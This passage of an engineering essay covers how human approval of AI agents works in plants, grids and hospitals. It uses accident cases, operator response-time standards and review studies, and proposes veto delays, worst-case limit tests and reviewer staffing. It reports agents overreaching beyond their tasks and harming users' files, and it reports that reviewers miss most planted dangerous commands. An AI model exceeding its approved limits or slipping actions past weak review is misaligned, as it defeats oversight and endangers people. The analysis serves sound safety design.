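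A slow runaway can also go unnoticed. At Seveso in Italy in July 1976, staff interrupted a batch for the weekend by shutting off the steam and the stirrer. Heat left in the jacket warmed the top layer of the liquid to about 180 °C and set off a slow decomposition that nobody knew about, which became a rapid runaway after seven hours. The relief device then released six tonnes of material, including about a kilogram of a highly toxic dioxin, over 18 square kilometres. Seven hours would have been ample time for a person to act, but process safety time is useful only if something detects the failure. An AI agent could create the same conditions by pausing a batch, which looks cautious.

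### T2 Laboratories, 19 December 2007

T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007 the reactor exploded during the company's 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32. No AI was involved. The times and temperatures come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The investigators inferred several of the operator's steps from the written procedure.

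| Time or temperature | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7:30 am | The operator starts the batch |
| About 11:00 am | The operator begins heating it to melt the sodium |
| 99 °C | The sodium has melted, and the operator probably starts the mixer |
| 149 °C | The operator probably turns the heating off, and the reaction's own heat keeps raising the temperature |
| 182 °C | The operator probably starts the cooling, but the temperature goes on rising |
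| 1:23 pm | The operator has a colleague phone the two owners about a cooling problem |
| 1:33 pm | The reactor bursts and its contents explode |

After the call, both owners drove back to the site. One went to the control room and then to the reactor, told an approaching worker to expect a fire, and returned to the control room, where the explosion killed him and the operator. Once people had recognized the problem and called for help, they had ten minutes before the explosion. The full process safety time is counted from when the cooling failed, and nobody knows exactly when that was.

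The final stage was fast because of a second reaction. T2 wanted the sodium to react with one ingredient at about 177 °C, but above 199 °C the sodium also reacted with the solvent. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory run the recipe in small sealed vessels, the temperature rose by up to about 22 °C per second and the pressure by up to about 37 bar per second. T2's rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, opened at nearly 28 bar. At the peak rate measured in the laboratory, the pressure would climb that far in less than a second.

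The investigators concluded that a disk of any size at that setting probably could not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 pounds per square inch probably could have, because it would have opened during the first, slower reaction and let some of the liquid boil off, taking heat and reactants with it. When a hazard has a slow stage and a fast one, the safeguard needs to act in the slow stage, even if that makes it trip more often.

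A quicker decision might not have helped at T2, because there was little anyone could have done. The reactor's cooling depended on a single water supply that one stuck valve could disable, and the operator had no immediate access to the backup water on site. An earlier version of the procedure told operators to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed, but the version in force that day gave no instructions for such an emergency. Opening the bypass might have worked if the supply valve was stuck, but would have helped less if a pipe was blocked.

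The plant's own data would also have misled a learning agent. In about 110 laboratory batches, the temperature never went above 193 °C, 6 °C below the point where the second reaction begins. The one-litre test reactor needed no cooling because a small vessel has much more surface for its volume than a large one. Three of the first ten full-scale batches overheated unexpectedly, but T2 adjusted the recipe, continued production and later made the batches a third larger. An agent trained on the later, mostly successful batches could have learned to control the first reaction well without seeing any evidence that the second existed.

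### Continuous plants that leave minutes

The time available to respond can be more predictable in plants that run continuously, and engineers often calculate it with a dynamic simulation. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) does this for a British refinery where stations reduce the pressure of steam and cool it by spraying in water. The steam normally leaves at 230 °C and enters older carbon-steel pipes designed for no more than 280 °C, so the harmful event is the pipe wall reaching 280 °C.

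If all the spray water fails, the steam reaches a trip setting of 400 °C after 3 minutes 47 seconds, and the pipe wall reaches its limit after 5 minutes 6 seconds, according to simulation results in the trade magazine PTQ (2025). That leaves 79 seconds for the safety system to shut a valve. Its sensor sits in a protective metal sleeve and takes 5 to 40 seconds to respond, and the 18-inch valve takes 9 to 18 seconds to close. Including the logic and signals, the whole response takes 15 to 60 seconds, which leaves only 19 seconds in the slowest case. If a person had to approve the shutdown, those 19 seconds would have to cover both the decision and the margin, so the trip is automatic.

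A second, milder failure is the loss of only one of the two water supplies. The steam reaches 280 °C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds. The refinery wanted to avoid a needless shutdown because restarting can take several shifts, so Gould proposed a second, lower trip at 280 °C with a five-minute timer. If the control system increases the remaining spray water and the steam cools in time, the timer stops. Otherwise the plant trips automatically, leaving 72 seconds for the valve to close.

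An AI agent or an operator could use those five minutes without making the plant's safety depend on the result. The calculation assumes no help from the ordinary controls, and it should assume none from an agent either. The delay must also be short enough for the worst failure that can start it. After a total loss of water, a five-minute timer would end too late, so the plant also needs the instant trip at 400 °C.

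The time available to respond can differ even between similar pieces of equipment. Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, simulated a loss of cooling water at two distillation columns in a Malaysian refinery. In the first column, an alarm sounded after about seven minutes and the relief valves opened two minutes later. In the second, the alarm sounded after three or four minutes and the valves opened about a minute later. The refinery changed its procedures to require control-room staff to isolate the first column within two minutes of the alarm and the second within one minute.

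Mukharror and colleagues attribute the second column's shorter time partly to vapour in its feed and partly to its control scheme, which returned less liquid to the column as the level in a drum fell. An agent that changed the feed or retuned the control scheme could shorten the minute operators have to respond, even if it left the cooling and the alarm unchanged. The relief valves were large enough to cope if nobody acted, so the plant did not rely on anyone meeting the new deadline.

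### Room pressure in a hospital

Hospitals keep some rooms at a slightly different pressure from the corridor so that air leaks in the safer direction. A tuberculosis patient's room has negative pressure, so air flows in and germs stay inside, while an operating theatre has positive pressure to keep corridor air out. CDC's *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003) reprints design rules that require a difference of at least 2.5 pascals (Pa), about one part in 40,000 of atmospheric pressure. Other rules require a larger difference, but a room may still meet them only narrowly. *Ventilation Performance Evaluation of a Negative-Pressurized Isolation Room for Emergency Departments* reports a measured pressure of −10.2 Pa in a room required to reach −10 Pa.

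A room's pressure depends on the balance between the air that fans supply and the air they extract. In a hypothetical isolation room, the supply duct brings in 500 cubic metres of air an hour and the exhaust removes 550. The other 50 leaks in around the door, and the room sits 10 Pa below the corridor. The pressure difference across a gap varies roughly with the square of the flow through it. If an agent slows the exhaust by 5% to save electricity, the leakage falls to 22.5 cubic metres an hour and the pressure difference to about 2 Pa, which is below the minimum in the CDC's guidelines. A 10% cut reduces the exhaust to 495, which is less than the supply, so air starts to leak out of the room.

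The air responds almost at once. A surplus of 50 cubic metres an hour adds about 14 litres each second, or one part in 3,000 of the room's air. In a sealed room, this would raise the pressure by about 34 Pa every second. A real room leaks, so its pressure settles at a smaller value within about a second. Most of the time before a reversal is therefore how long the fan takes to slow down or the damper takes to turn, which may be a few seconds.

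Hospitals can easily miss such short events. In *Spatial and Temporal Variations in Indoor Environmental Conditions, Human Occupancy*, researchers took readings every five minutes from pressure sensors at the patient-room doorways of a new hospital. That is enough to show how a room normally runs, but a one-minute reversal could fall between two readings. Opening a door also removes the pressure difference, so an alarm with no delay would sound whenever a nurse walked in. The CDC guidelines call for allowances to prevent nuisance alarms, and any delay added to do this counts as detection time. *Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in intensive care unit* adds that pressure indicators tend to lose their calibration, so an agent could be working from a wrong reading.

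A brief airflow reversal in a patient's room does less harm than a burst reactor. If air leaked out at 50 cubic metres an hour for one minute, the corridor would receive 0.8 cubic metres, about 2% of the room's air. The risk depends on how much air escapes and who is standing outside, so the harm has no single starting point and the designer has to choose one. For a highly infectious patient, the sensible choice is the moment the flow reverses, which leaves no time for case-by-case approval.

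The current American standard for hospital ventilation is ANSI/ASHRAE/ASHE Standard 170-2025. ASHE (2025), the society of hospital engineers that helps publish it, notes that local authorities enforce different editions, so a designer must first find out which one applies. The rules have consistently restricted changes to room pressure. The older rules in the CDC guidelines forbid energy-saving systems from upsetting the pressure balance between room and corridor. According to ACHR News, the 2017 edition made clear that controls for changing the pressure relationship between spaces are prohibited in every kind of space. An agent should therefore have no setting that reverses a room's pressure, and designers should check whether any fan or damper it controls could do the same.

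### Clearing the air, and keeping it cool

Once germs are in the air, ventilation removes them gradually. Hospitals express the airflow as air changes per hour, the volume of air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. If the fresh air mixes perfectly, the fraction of the contamination left after t minutes at n air changes an hour is

fraction left = e^(−n·t/60)

For 99% removal, the fraction left is 0.01, so t = 60 × ln(100) ÷ n. This gives 23 minutes at 12 air changes an hour and 46 minutes at 6.

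| Air changes per hour | 99% removed | 99.9% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 6 | 46 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 2 | 138 minutes | 207 minutes |

The CDC publishes these times for an empty room, where nobody is adding germs. Air rarely mixes perfectly, so real rooms take longer. The last row matters after a pressure reversal because CDC guidelines require only two air changes an hour in a patient corridor. Even if an automatic controller stops a leak within a minute, traces could stay in the corridor for two hours.

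Staff use these times to decide when to enter a room without a mask, and an agent can make the times wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose an infectious patient leaves a room that has 12 air changes an hour, and a nurse plans to go in after 23 minutes. Ten minutes after the patient leaves, the agent detects that the room is empty and halves the airflow. When the nurse enters, 3.7% of the contamination remains instead of 1%, and reaching 1% would have taken 36 minutes. The older rules allow a lower airflow in an unoccupied room, provided the direction of flow stays the same and the full rate returns whenever someone uses the room. But a sensor that detects people doesn't measure whether the air is clean. A person has enough time to approve the change if the request shows when the last patient left and how much contamination remains.

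Temperature usually leaves longer still, because walls, floors and equipment absorb heat. The rules reprinted by the CDC give 20 to 23 °C as the range for an operating theatre. Take an invented theatre at 20 °C that would eventually settle at 28 °C without cooling, with a time constant of one hour. Its temperature after t minutes is

T(t) = 28 − 8 · e^(−t/60)

which reaches 23 °C after 28 minutes. A building's engineers can measure the real time constant by turning off the cooling in an empty theatre and recording the temperature. They should keep the fans running normally during the test. If the agent saves energy by slowing the supply fan instead of raising the temperature setpoint, the theatre can lose its positive pressure within seconds, and the 28 minutes no longer apply.

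## Working out how long a human reviewer needs

In the worked cases, the time available for a decision ranges from less than five seconds for a falling grid frequency to about 16 minutes for a reactor that has lost its cooling. A person can approve an AI agent's responses case by case only if the review takes less time than is available. Review time runs from the alarm, or from the agent's proposal, until the person's decision reaches the equipment. Chemical and nuclear engineers have estimated review time for decades because many of their plants rely on operators to respond to alarms. Reviewing an agent's proposals is a newer job, and recent experiments suggest that people often do it badly.

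### The steps of a review

A person dealing with a fault notices it, diagnoses the cause, decides what to do, acts, and confirms that the action worked. Most of the durations below come from *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, by the process-safety consultant Bridges (2017).

| Step | Measured or standard time |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Seconds for an alarm in a staffed control room; four hours or more if staff find faults on four-hourly rounds |
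| Diagnosing and deciding | 5 minutes in a simple unit, 10 minutes in a complex one |
| Acting | Differs for each action, so the plant times it in drills |
| Confirming | No standard figure |

Companies usually allow more time for diagnosis than for any other step. Bridges notes that they typically allow ten minutes, although operators normally decide in less than a minute after the kind of alarm a plant would rely on. The shorter allowance of five minutes assumes an unmistakable alarm, a control room that is always staffed, and a written troubleshooting guide. If the fault is new to the operators, Bridges does not let the plant count their response as a safeguard.

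People can be much faster when they have little to diagnose. In August 2019, staff in Great Britain's grid control room gave their first reserve instructions about 30 seconds after the lightning strike. They did not need to know why the frequency was falling to know that the grid needed more power.

In drills at chemical sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator finished in time. But the card meant operators didn't have to notice the alarm themselves, and a drill is less stressful than an emergency, so Bridges suggests doubling the error rate measured in drills.

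Confirming happens after the decision has reached the equipment, so it isn't part of the review time. But if a valve sticks, the operator needs time to notice and try something else, and the designer should include that time in the margin.

### How much credit an alarm gets

Safety engineers measure a safeguard by how much it reduces risk. If operators fail to stop the hazard after one alarm in ten, the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten. *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, by Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, gives this as the typical value in the international standard IEC 61511. For a person under stress, the standard gives a failure probability between 50% and 100%.

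The British regulator, HSE, uses the same factor of ten as a threshold. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by up to ten times as a low integrity safety instrumented alarm function (LISIAF), which needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If a company claims a larger reduction, the alarm becomes a safety instrumented alarm function (SIAF), and HSE treats it as a safety instrumented system. The stricter standard then applies to the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve. HSE's guidance does not give a figure for the operator's reliability, so the company has to justify its own.

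Fialkowski and colleagues think a factor of 100 is possible for a well-designed alarm with its own separate display, but difficult to achieve in practice. They also describe conditions in which the factor should be one, meaning no credit at all. An operator should receive about six alarms an hour on average and can manage at most 12. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood. If the average exceeds 12 an hour, floods take up more than 5% of the time, or nobody monitors the alarm rate, the plant may have no grounds to count on a response to any alarm. False alarms also make operators less likely to respond, and operators almost stop responding as the share of false alarms approaches half.

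Six alarms an hour is one every ten minutes, which matches the time Bridges allows for a decision in a complex unit. An agent's proposals take up the same attention, so it makes sense to count them towards the limit. If an operator already receives six alarms an hour, an agent that makes a proposal every five minutes brings the total to 18 an hour.

Bridges also requires the response to be independent of whatever caused the fault. An operator whose mistake caused the fault gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or misunderstanding behind the mistake may still affect them. By the same reasoning, a plant should not credit a reviewer with catching an agent's errors if the reviewer knows about the plant only from the agent's summary.

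### Minimum response times

Several organisations set a minimum time below which a design should not depend on a person. For chemical plants, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) uses a figure from EEMUA's alarm guide. For nuclear plants, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, gives its own rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) and quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

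| Where it applies | Minimum time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, response from the control room | 5 minutes | Bridges |
| Chemical plant, response out in the plant | 10 minutes | Bridges |
| Safety alarms in the process industries | 20 to 30 minutes | EEMUA's guide 191, 2007 edition |
| British nuclear sites | About 30 minutes | ONR |
| Nuclear reactors internationally | 30 minutes in the control room, 60 in the field | IAEA guide SSG-2, as example values |

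These minimums do not all cover the same steps. EEMUA's figure includes the time to act, while ONR's 30 minutes cover only noticing, diagnosing and planning. ONR counts from when the operator receives the warning, but the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event.

ONR explains that the 30 minutes is a design rule, meant to make companies install automatic safety systems large enough to cope alone at first. The figure did not come from measuring operators. The reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after an event begins, when they face stress and many alarms without yet understanding the situation. ONR is consulting on a 2026 edition of its safety principles, so designers should check the current text.

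ONR accepts shorter times for some tasks. A crane driver who gets an alarm, for example, is already attending to the load, has few possible faults to consider and can always make things safe by stopping. Unless the safe answer is always the same, a reviewer with an approval button needs time to diagnose the state of the plant and judge whether the agent's proposal suits it, even though pressing the button is simple.

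Many alarms fall short of the minimums. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults on a column that recovers xylene. All three left operators much less than 20 minutes to respond, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as safeguards. An earlier alarm would help a little. In one fault, the alarm sounded at 80 °C and the compressor's limit was 120 °C. An alarm at 70 °C would give 25% more time if the temperature rose at a constant rate. But the compressor normally ran at 62 °C, so the earlier alarm would probably cause more false alarms.

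American practice relies more on evidence from the individual plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem Unit 2 reactor that gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch over the emergency cooling after a small pipe break. The company lacked adequate evidence for the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew tests had not covered it. Anyone who claims a short review time for an agent's proposals needs equivalent evidence from timing reviewers on wrong proposals as well as good ones.

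### Curves of failure against time

A time-reliability curve shows how the probability of human failure falls as people get more time. Bridges quotes two points from Swain's 1983 work on diagnosis in nuclear control rooms. Workers have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they have 10 minutes, and 99% if they have 40. The simplest curve through both points is

failure probability = 0.1 · (10/t)^1.66

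where t is the time in minutes. It gives 3% at 20 minutes and 32% at five, and it reaches certain failure at two and a half. Only the points at 10 and 40 minutes are Swain's, so the figures for very short times are rough extrapolations.

Bridges's own method starts from a very low error rate and multiplies it by factors for stress, fatigue, training and time. In the worked example, an operator who practises a response twice a year and has the expected amount of time fails about 8% of the time. With only two-thirds of that time, the time factor is ten and the failure probability rises to 79%. If the time is inadequate, the method sets the probability at 100%. With more than four times the expected time, and more than 20 minutes in all, it falls to 0.8%.

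Results from simulators and drills support the direction of these curves better than their exact values. According to Bridges, nuclear operators who take a test every year respond correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. That figure agrees with Swain's first point, but it rests on power companies' internal records and partly on Swain's own work. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one.

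An experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant illustrates the warning. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, had three faults to handle. The number of alarms was among the best predictors of whether someone would fail, while reaction time had no predictive value. The experiment did not vary how long people had to respond, so the result does not contradict the curves, but it does mean that a quick reviewer is not necessarily reliable. The curves are therefore more useful for rejecting a review that is clearly too short than for proving that one is long enough.

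### How well people review automated advice

Amazu and colleagues also tested whether AI advice helped by dividing the volunteers into four groups with increasing support. The table shows the chance of success on the two harder faults, as estimated by one of their statistical models.

| Support | Failed nitrogen supply | Overheating reactor with an alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 22% |
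| Prioritised alarms | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% |
| All of these and AI advice | 91% | 31% |

The AI detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. It made people faster in the two simpler faults, but it did not reduce the error rate by a statistically significant amount in the alarm flood. A second model ranked the AI group first in the flood, but with a 45% chance of success, so the ranking is uncertain. The evidence for prioritising alarms was clearer, because doing so significantly reduced errors in the flood. A plant that wants faster reviews should probably prioritise its alarms before it adds an agent.

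People who approve many actions one after another tend to stop checking them. Anthropic, an AI company, tested this with its coding agent and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

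A reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.2, using the same measure as an alarm's credit. If an agent proposed one dangerous action a month, about ten of the 12 in a year would get through, compared with about one if the reviewer achieved the usual factor of ten. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, a factor of about nine.

These numbers do not transfer directly to a control room. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers also had to spot one bad command among many routine ones, whereas an operator answering an alarm has already been alerted to a problem. But a person who approves an agent's setpoint changes all day has much the same task as the testers.

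Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although plans may also need more changes.

Other evidence from software also suggests that asking for a person's approval doesn't ensure effective review. In one design tested in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for which actions an agent could take alone and which needed permission. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, found that weak review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed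 a command without making its effect clear. A request to set a valve to 38% would also leave its effect unclear unless it showed the expected temperature or pressure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. On an operator's screen, rejecting a proposal should therefore take no more steps than approving it.

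Time pressure can make over-reliance worse without making it more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, participants under time pressure did not give in to wrong advice more often, but they gave the AI's advice more weight, and their average performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make a plant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of a reviewer who tires with each request, not on tests with people. A plant can test its own reviewers by inserting proposals with known errors among the agent's and counting how many the reviewers miss, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. The control system must discard any inserted proposal that a reviewer approves.

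### The agent's own delay

The agent's computing time counts towards the review time, but reviewers under pressure may not wait for its proposal. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians simulated emergencies involving children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each case was a recording of about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. In half the cases, an AI display gave recommendations at the end of the recording, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

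About a third of the recommendations (134 of 408) appeared after the clinicians had answered and moved on. The display still seemed to help, since the clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI support. Part of the benefit may have come from the patient information it showed during the recording. The clinicians rarely changed an answer to match a wrong recommendation, which is more encouraging than the results from coding. However, they were trained experts who had often made up their minds before the advice arrived.

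Showing the AI's recommendation earlier can save time, but reviewers may rely too much on a wrong one. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. In another, people who first saw a wrong prediction were less likely to adjust their answers enough when they had less time. A designer who shows the recommendation immediately to save time should therefore test how often reviewers follow a wrong one.

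The agent's measurements also get older during the review. In the earlier example of a voltage rising by 0.25 kV per second, if the agent takes 15 seconds and the reviewer takes 60, the voltage will have risen by almost 19 kV since the agent's measurements. The control system needs to check the proposal against fresh measurements before carrying it out.

### Comparing review time with available time

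For the comparison, suppose an operator takes 30 seconds to notice an alarm, the agent takes a minute to make a proposal, and entering the decision takes another 30 seconds. Adding Bridges's five or ten minutes for diagnosis and decision gives a review time of 7 to 12 minutes. For the grid, the 30 seconds from Great Britain in 2019 can serve as a best case that includes no delay for an agent.

The reactor at 400 K (127 °C) is the only borderline case. The 16 minutes available are enough for either review and leave 14 minutes for diagnosis, which gives a failure probability of about 6% on the curve through Swain's points. But 16 minutes is less than EEMUA's minimum for a safety alarm. Bridges also prefers operators to finish within half the process safety time, which here is 10 of the 20 minutes, so only the shorter review fits. At 405 K, noticing the alarm, waiting for the agent and entering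 the decision take up the whole two minutes, leaving no time for diagnosis.

| Decision | Available decision time | Review time | Can case-by-case approval work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arresting a frequency fall, as in Great Britain in 2019 | Less than 5 seconds | 30 seconds at best | No. The reserves must start automatically. |
| Stopping a voltage rise, as in Spain in 2025 | Less than 57 seconds, before subtracting detection and switching | 30 seconds at best, normally 7 to 12 minutes | No. Operators would also have to choose which reactors to connect. |
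| Starting backup cooling on the invented reactor at 400 K | About 16 minutes | 7 to 12 minutes | Only for a familiar, rehearsed action, with an automatic safeguard in case nobody responds. |
| Starting backup cooling on the same reactor at 405 K | About 2 minutes | 7 to 12 minutes | No. The cooling must start automatically. |
| Correcting a fan fault in an isolation room before the airflow reverses | None | About 7 minutes | No. People can still review optional changes to the airflow in advance. |

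## Deciding what people approve in advance and what they approve case by case

The designer has to choose a form of approval for each type of action an AI agent can take, rather than one for the agent as a whole. For example, an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation might let an empty operating theatre warm up to save energy, or speed up a fan when an isolation room starts to lose its negative pressure. A person has plenty of time to consider the first action but almost none for the second.

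### Two tests for each type of action

Whether people approve an action in advance or case by case depends on whether they can review it in the time available for the decision, and whether a person or a machine can undo a wrong action before it does harm.

| | The result can be undone in time | The result cannot be undone in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Review fits** | A delay during which a person may veto | Case-by-case approval |
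| **Review does not fit** | Advance approval within limits | No authority for the agent |

If waiting costs only money, as with the operating theatre, the decision has no fixed deadline, so there is always time for a review. The second question also needs an estimate in seconds or minutes, because the time to notice the mistake, move the equipment back and let the plant recover must be shorter than the time the mistake takes to do harm.

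| Action | Does a review fit? | Can it be undone in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the temperature setpoint of an empty operating theatre by 1 °C | Yes | Yes | Veto delay |
| Pausing a chemical batch for the weekend | Yes | Not reliably. At Seveso, nobody noticed the slow runaway that followed. | Case-by-case approval |
| Changing a battery's output when grid frequency falls | No | Yes, if the battery is small enough | Advance approval within limits |
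| Releasing a reactor's contents during a runaway | No | No | No authority |

Even if people withhold authority from the agent, a relief device or an interlock can still protect the plant by releasing the reactor's contents. Engineers can analyse the fixed logic of either one completely before they install it.

The battery example shows why the second test needs a number. Great Britain's grid held 219.6 GW·s of rotational energy in August 2019. If an agent wrongly discharged 100 MW into that grid and nothing else responded, the frequency would rise by about 0.011 Hz per second, or 0.5 Hz in 44 seconds. An automatic check could detect and reverse the error in that time. With 1,000 MW of batteries, the same error would raise the frequency by 0.5 Hz in 4.4 seconds. The approval therefore needs to cap the total power under the agent's control. The cap should cover every site that runs the same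 model, because identical copies can make the same mistake at the same time.

An action can also change category as the plant's state changes. In the hypothetical reactor from the earlier sections, a person has about 16 minutes to decide on backup cooling when the reactor is at 400 K, but only two minutes at 405 K. The designer can classify the action by the worst state in which the agent might take it, or keep the reactor at 400 K so that a person still has time to review it.

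### Delays that allow a veto

With a veto delay, the agent announces what it is about to do, waits for a fixed time, and goes ahead unless someone objects. Under case-by-case approval, the agent does nothing until someone approves. A veto delay is therefore useful when failing to act would be more dangerous than acting wrongly.

The delay has a lower and an upper bound:

review time ≤ veto delay ≤ available decision time

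With the reactor at 400 K, a 12-minute delay leaves time for the slower of the two reviews. The backup cooling then starts even if the operator has gone to look at a pump, with about four minutes to spare. At 405 K, the same wait would be fatal, so the control system has to remove the delay as the temperature rises.

A delay before an agent acts provides very little oversight if it is shorter than the time people need to review the action. If an agent gives 30 seconds' notice of an action that takes seven minutes to review, people have in effect approved the action in advance, and the designer should set limits accordingly.

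Silence is harder to interpret when the action is optional. An operator who doesn't object to an energy-saving change may agree with it, or may not be at the desk. Cancelling the change unless someone acknowledges the notice removes that doubt and takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the person read the notice carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and people who can let an action through by doing nothing are unlikely to do better. Veto delays should therefore be limited to actions that someone can undo.

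### How many reviewers the plant needs

Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to review. The number of full-time reviewers is

40 × 3 ÷ 60 = 2

These two people would have no spare time, so any cluster of proposals would start a backlog that would tend to grow. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely around three minutes, a queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of 80 seconds with three reviewers and 16 seconds with four. The wait uses up some of the time available for review, so a plant that allows only a few minutes for review may need the fourth person.

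The plant also has to staff these seats at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so one seat takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and three seats take about 13, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

Reviewing a proposal may take longer than three minutes. Bridges allows five minutes for diagnosis in a simple unit. At that rate, 40 proposals an hour would take 200 minutes to review and need at least four reviewers. If proposals tire people as alarms do, one person can manage at most 12 an hour, so 40 would also need four people, with no alarms to answer as well. At the recommended average of six an hour, they would need seven people.

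Reducing the number of proposals is usually cheaper. If 36 of the 40 are small moves that pass the second test, people can approve them in advance within limits, and the other four take 12 minutes of review an hour. The time needed to read veto notices still counts as review time, since a notice that nobody has time to read provides no oversight.

A shortage of reviewers is a bad reason to move an action from case-by-case approval to advance approval, because it does not make mistakes any easier to undo. If a plant has too few reviewers to approve case by case the actions where a mistake would be irreversible, it should have the agent propose fewer of them.

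### Remedial action schemes

Electricity grids already have a well-developed form of advance approval, the remedial action scheme. This is automatic logic that detects a particular event, such as the loss of a line, and responds with a set action, such as tripping a generator. People approve the logic months ahead. They then either arm the scheme themselves when grid conditions require it or set a rule for when it is armed. If the event occurs while the scheme is armed, relays and fast computers respond in a fraction of a second.

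NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives a simple example in *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). Two lines connect a group of generators to the customers they supply, and neither line can carry the full output alone. When one line fails, the scheme disconnects generators or reduces their output to a level the other line can carry. Suppose the generators produce up to 900 MW and each line can carry 600 MW (these figures are invented). The scheme needs to be armed only when output is above 600 MW, and at full output it has to remove 300 MW.

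Before such a scheme enters service, its owner must send the design to the Reliability Coordinator, the organisation responsible for that part of the grid's reliability. The coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before the scheme can operate. NERC chose the coordinator partly because it has a view of a wide area of the grid and is less likely than the owner to have a stake in the scheme. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) order made this approval process part of US federal regulation.

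Approval is followed by regular checks:

| When | What people must do |
|---|---|
| Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate | Analyse whether the trigger was right, whether the scheme worked as designed, and whether it had side effects |
| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | Submit a plan to correct it |
| At least every five years | Check that the scheme still solves the problem and does not interfere with other schemes |
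| At least every six years, or 12 for schemes that cannot cause a wider failure | Test that it works |

The most useful part of this model for an AI agent is the test for accidental operation. Planners have to assume that one faulty component sets off the scheme when nothing is wrong. The grid must then remain stable, with no cascade, no overloaded equipment and voltages within limits. (Schemes with limited impact face a lighter test.)

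The equivalent for an agent is to assume that it gives the worst command its limits allow, at the worst moment. In the hypothetical isolation room, fans supply 500 cubic metres of air an hour and extract 550, which keeps the room 10 Pa below the corridor. Suppose a hospital wants to let an agent adjust each fan by up to 3%. Slowing the exhaust by 3% leaves a difference of 4.5 Pa, and speeding up the supply by 3% leaves 4.9 Pa. Both differences are above the 2.5 Pa minimum in the CDC's guidelines. Making both changes at once leaves only 1.4 Pa, so the hospital should reject the limits even though each looks safe separately.

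This test also lets people approve a learned model that nobody can fully analyse. A remedial action scheme has a short list of triggers and responses, and planners can simulate each one. They cannot simulate every decision an agent might make, but they can simulate the extremes its limits allow. Approval then depends on the limits being safe, and the agent's skill affects only how well the plant performs within them.

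Even careful approval can miss faults. The compliance process for Hornsea wind farm found no problem with the turbine controls that later failed in August 2019. The duty to analyse every operation and failure is therefore as important as the original approval.

### Who may change the limits, and when approval ends

NERC requires a new approval if the owner changes the conditions a scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its redundancy, or its logic (except to correct an error). The owner does not need new approval to replace a part with a similar one or to change only a threshold, such as lowering the flow at which a scheme is armed from 500 MW to 450 MW.

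That exemption should not extend to an AI agent's limits. When an owner moves the threshold of a fixed scheme, the same known action happens a little earlier or later. A wider limit can take a learned model into states where nobody has tested it. Retraining is also closer to a change of logic than to a replacement part, even if the supplier presents it as a routine update. A reasonable division of authority would be:

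| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Narrowing a limit or switching the agent off | Any operator on shift, immediately |
| Widening a limit or adding a type of action | The original approvers, after they repeat the worst-case test |
| Installing a retrained model, a new version or new instructions | The original approvers, after new tests |
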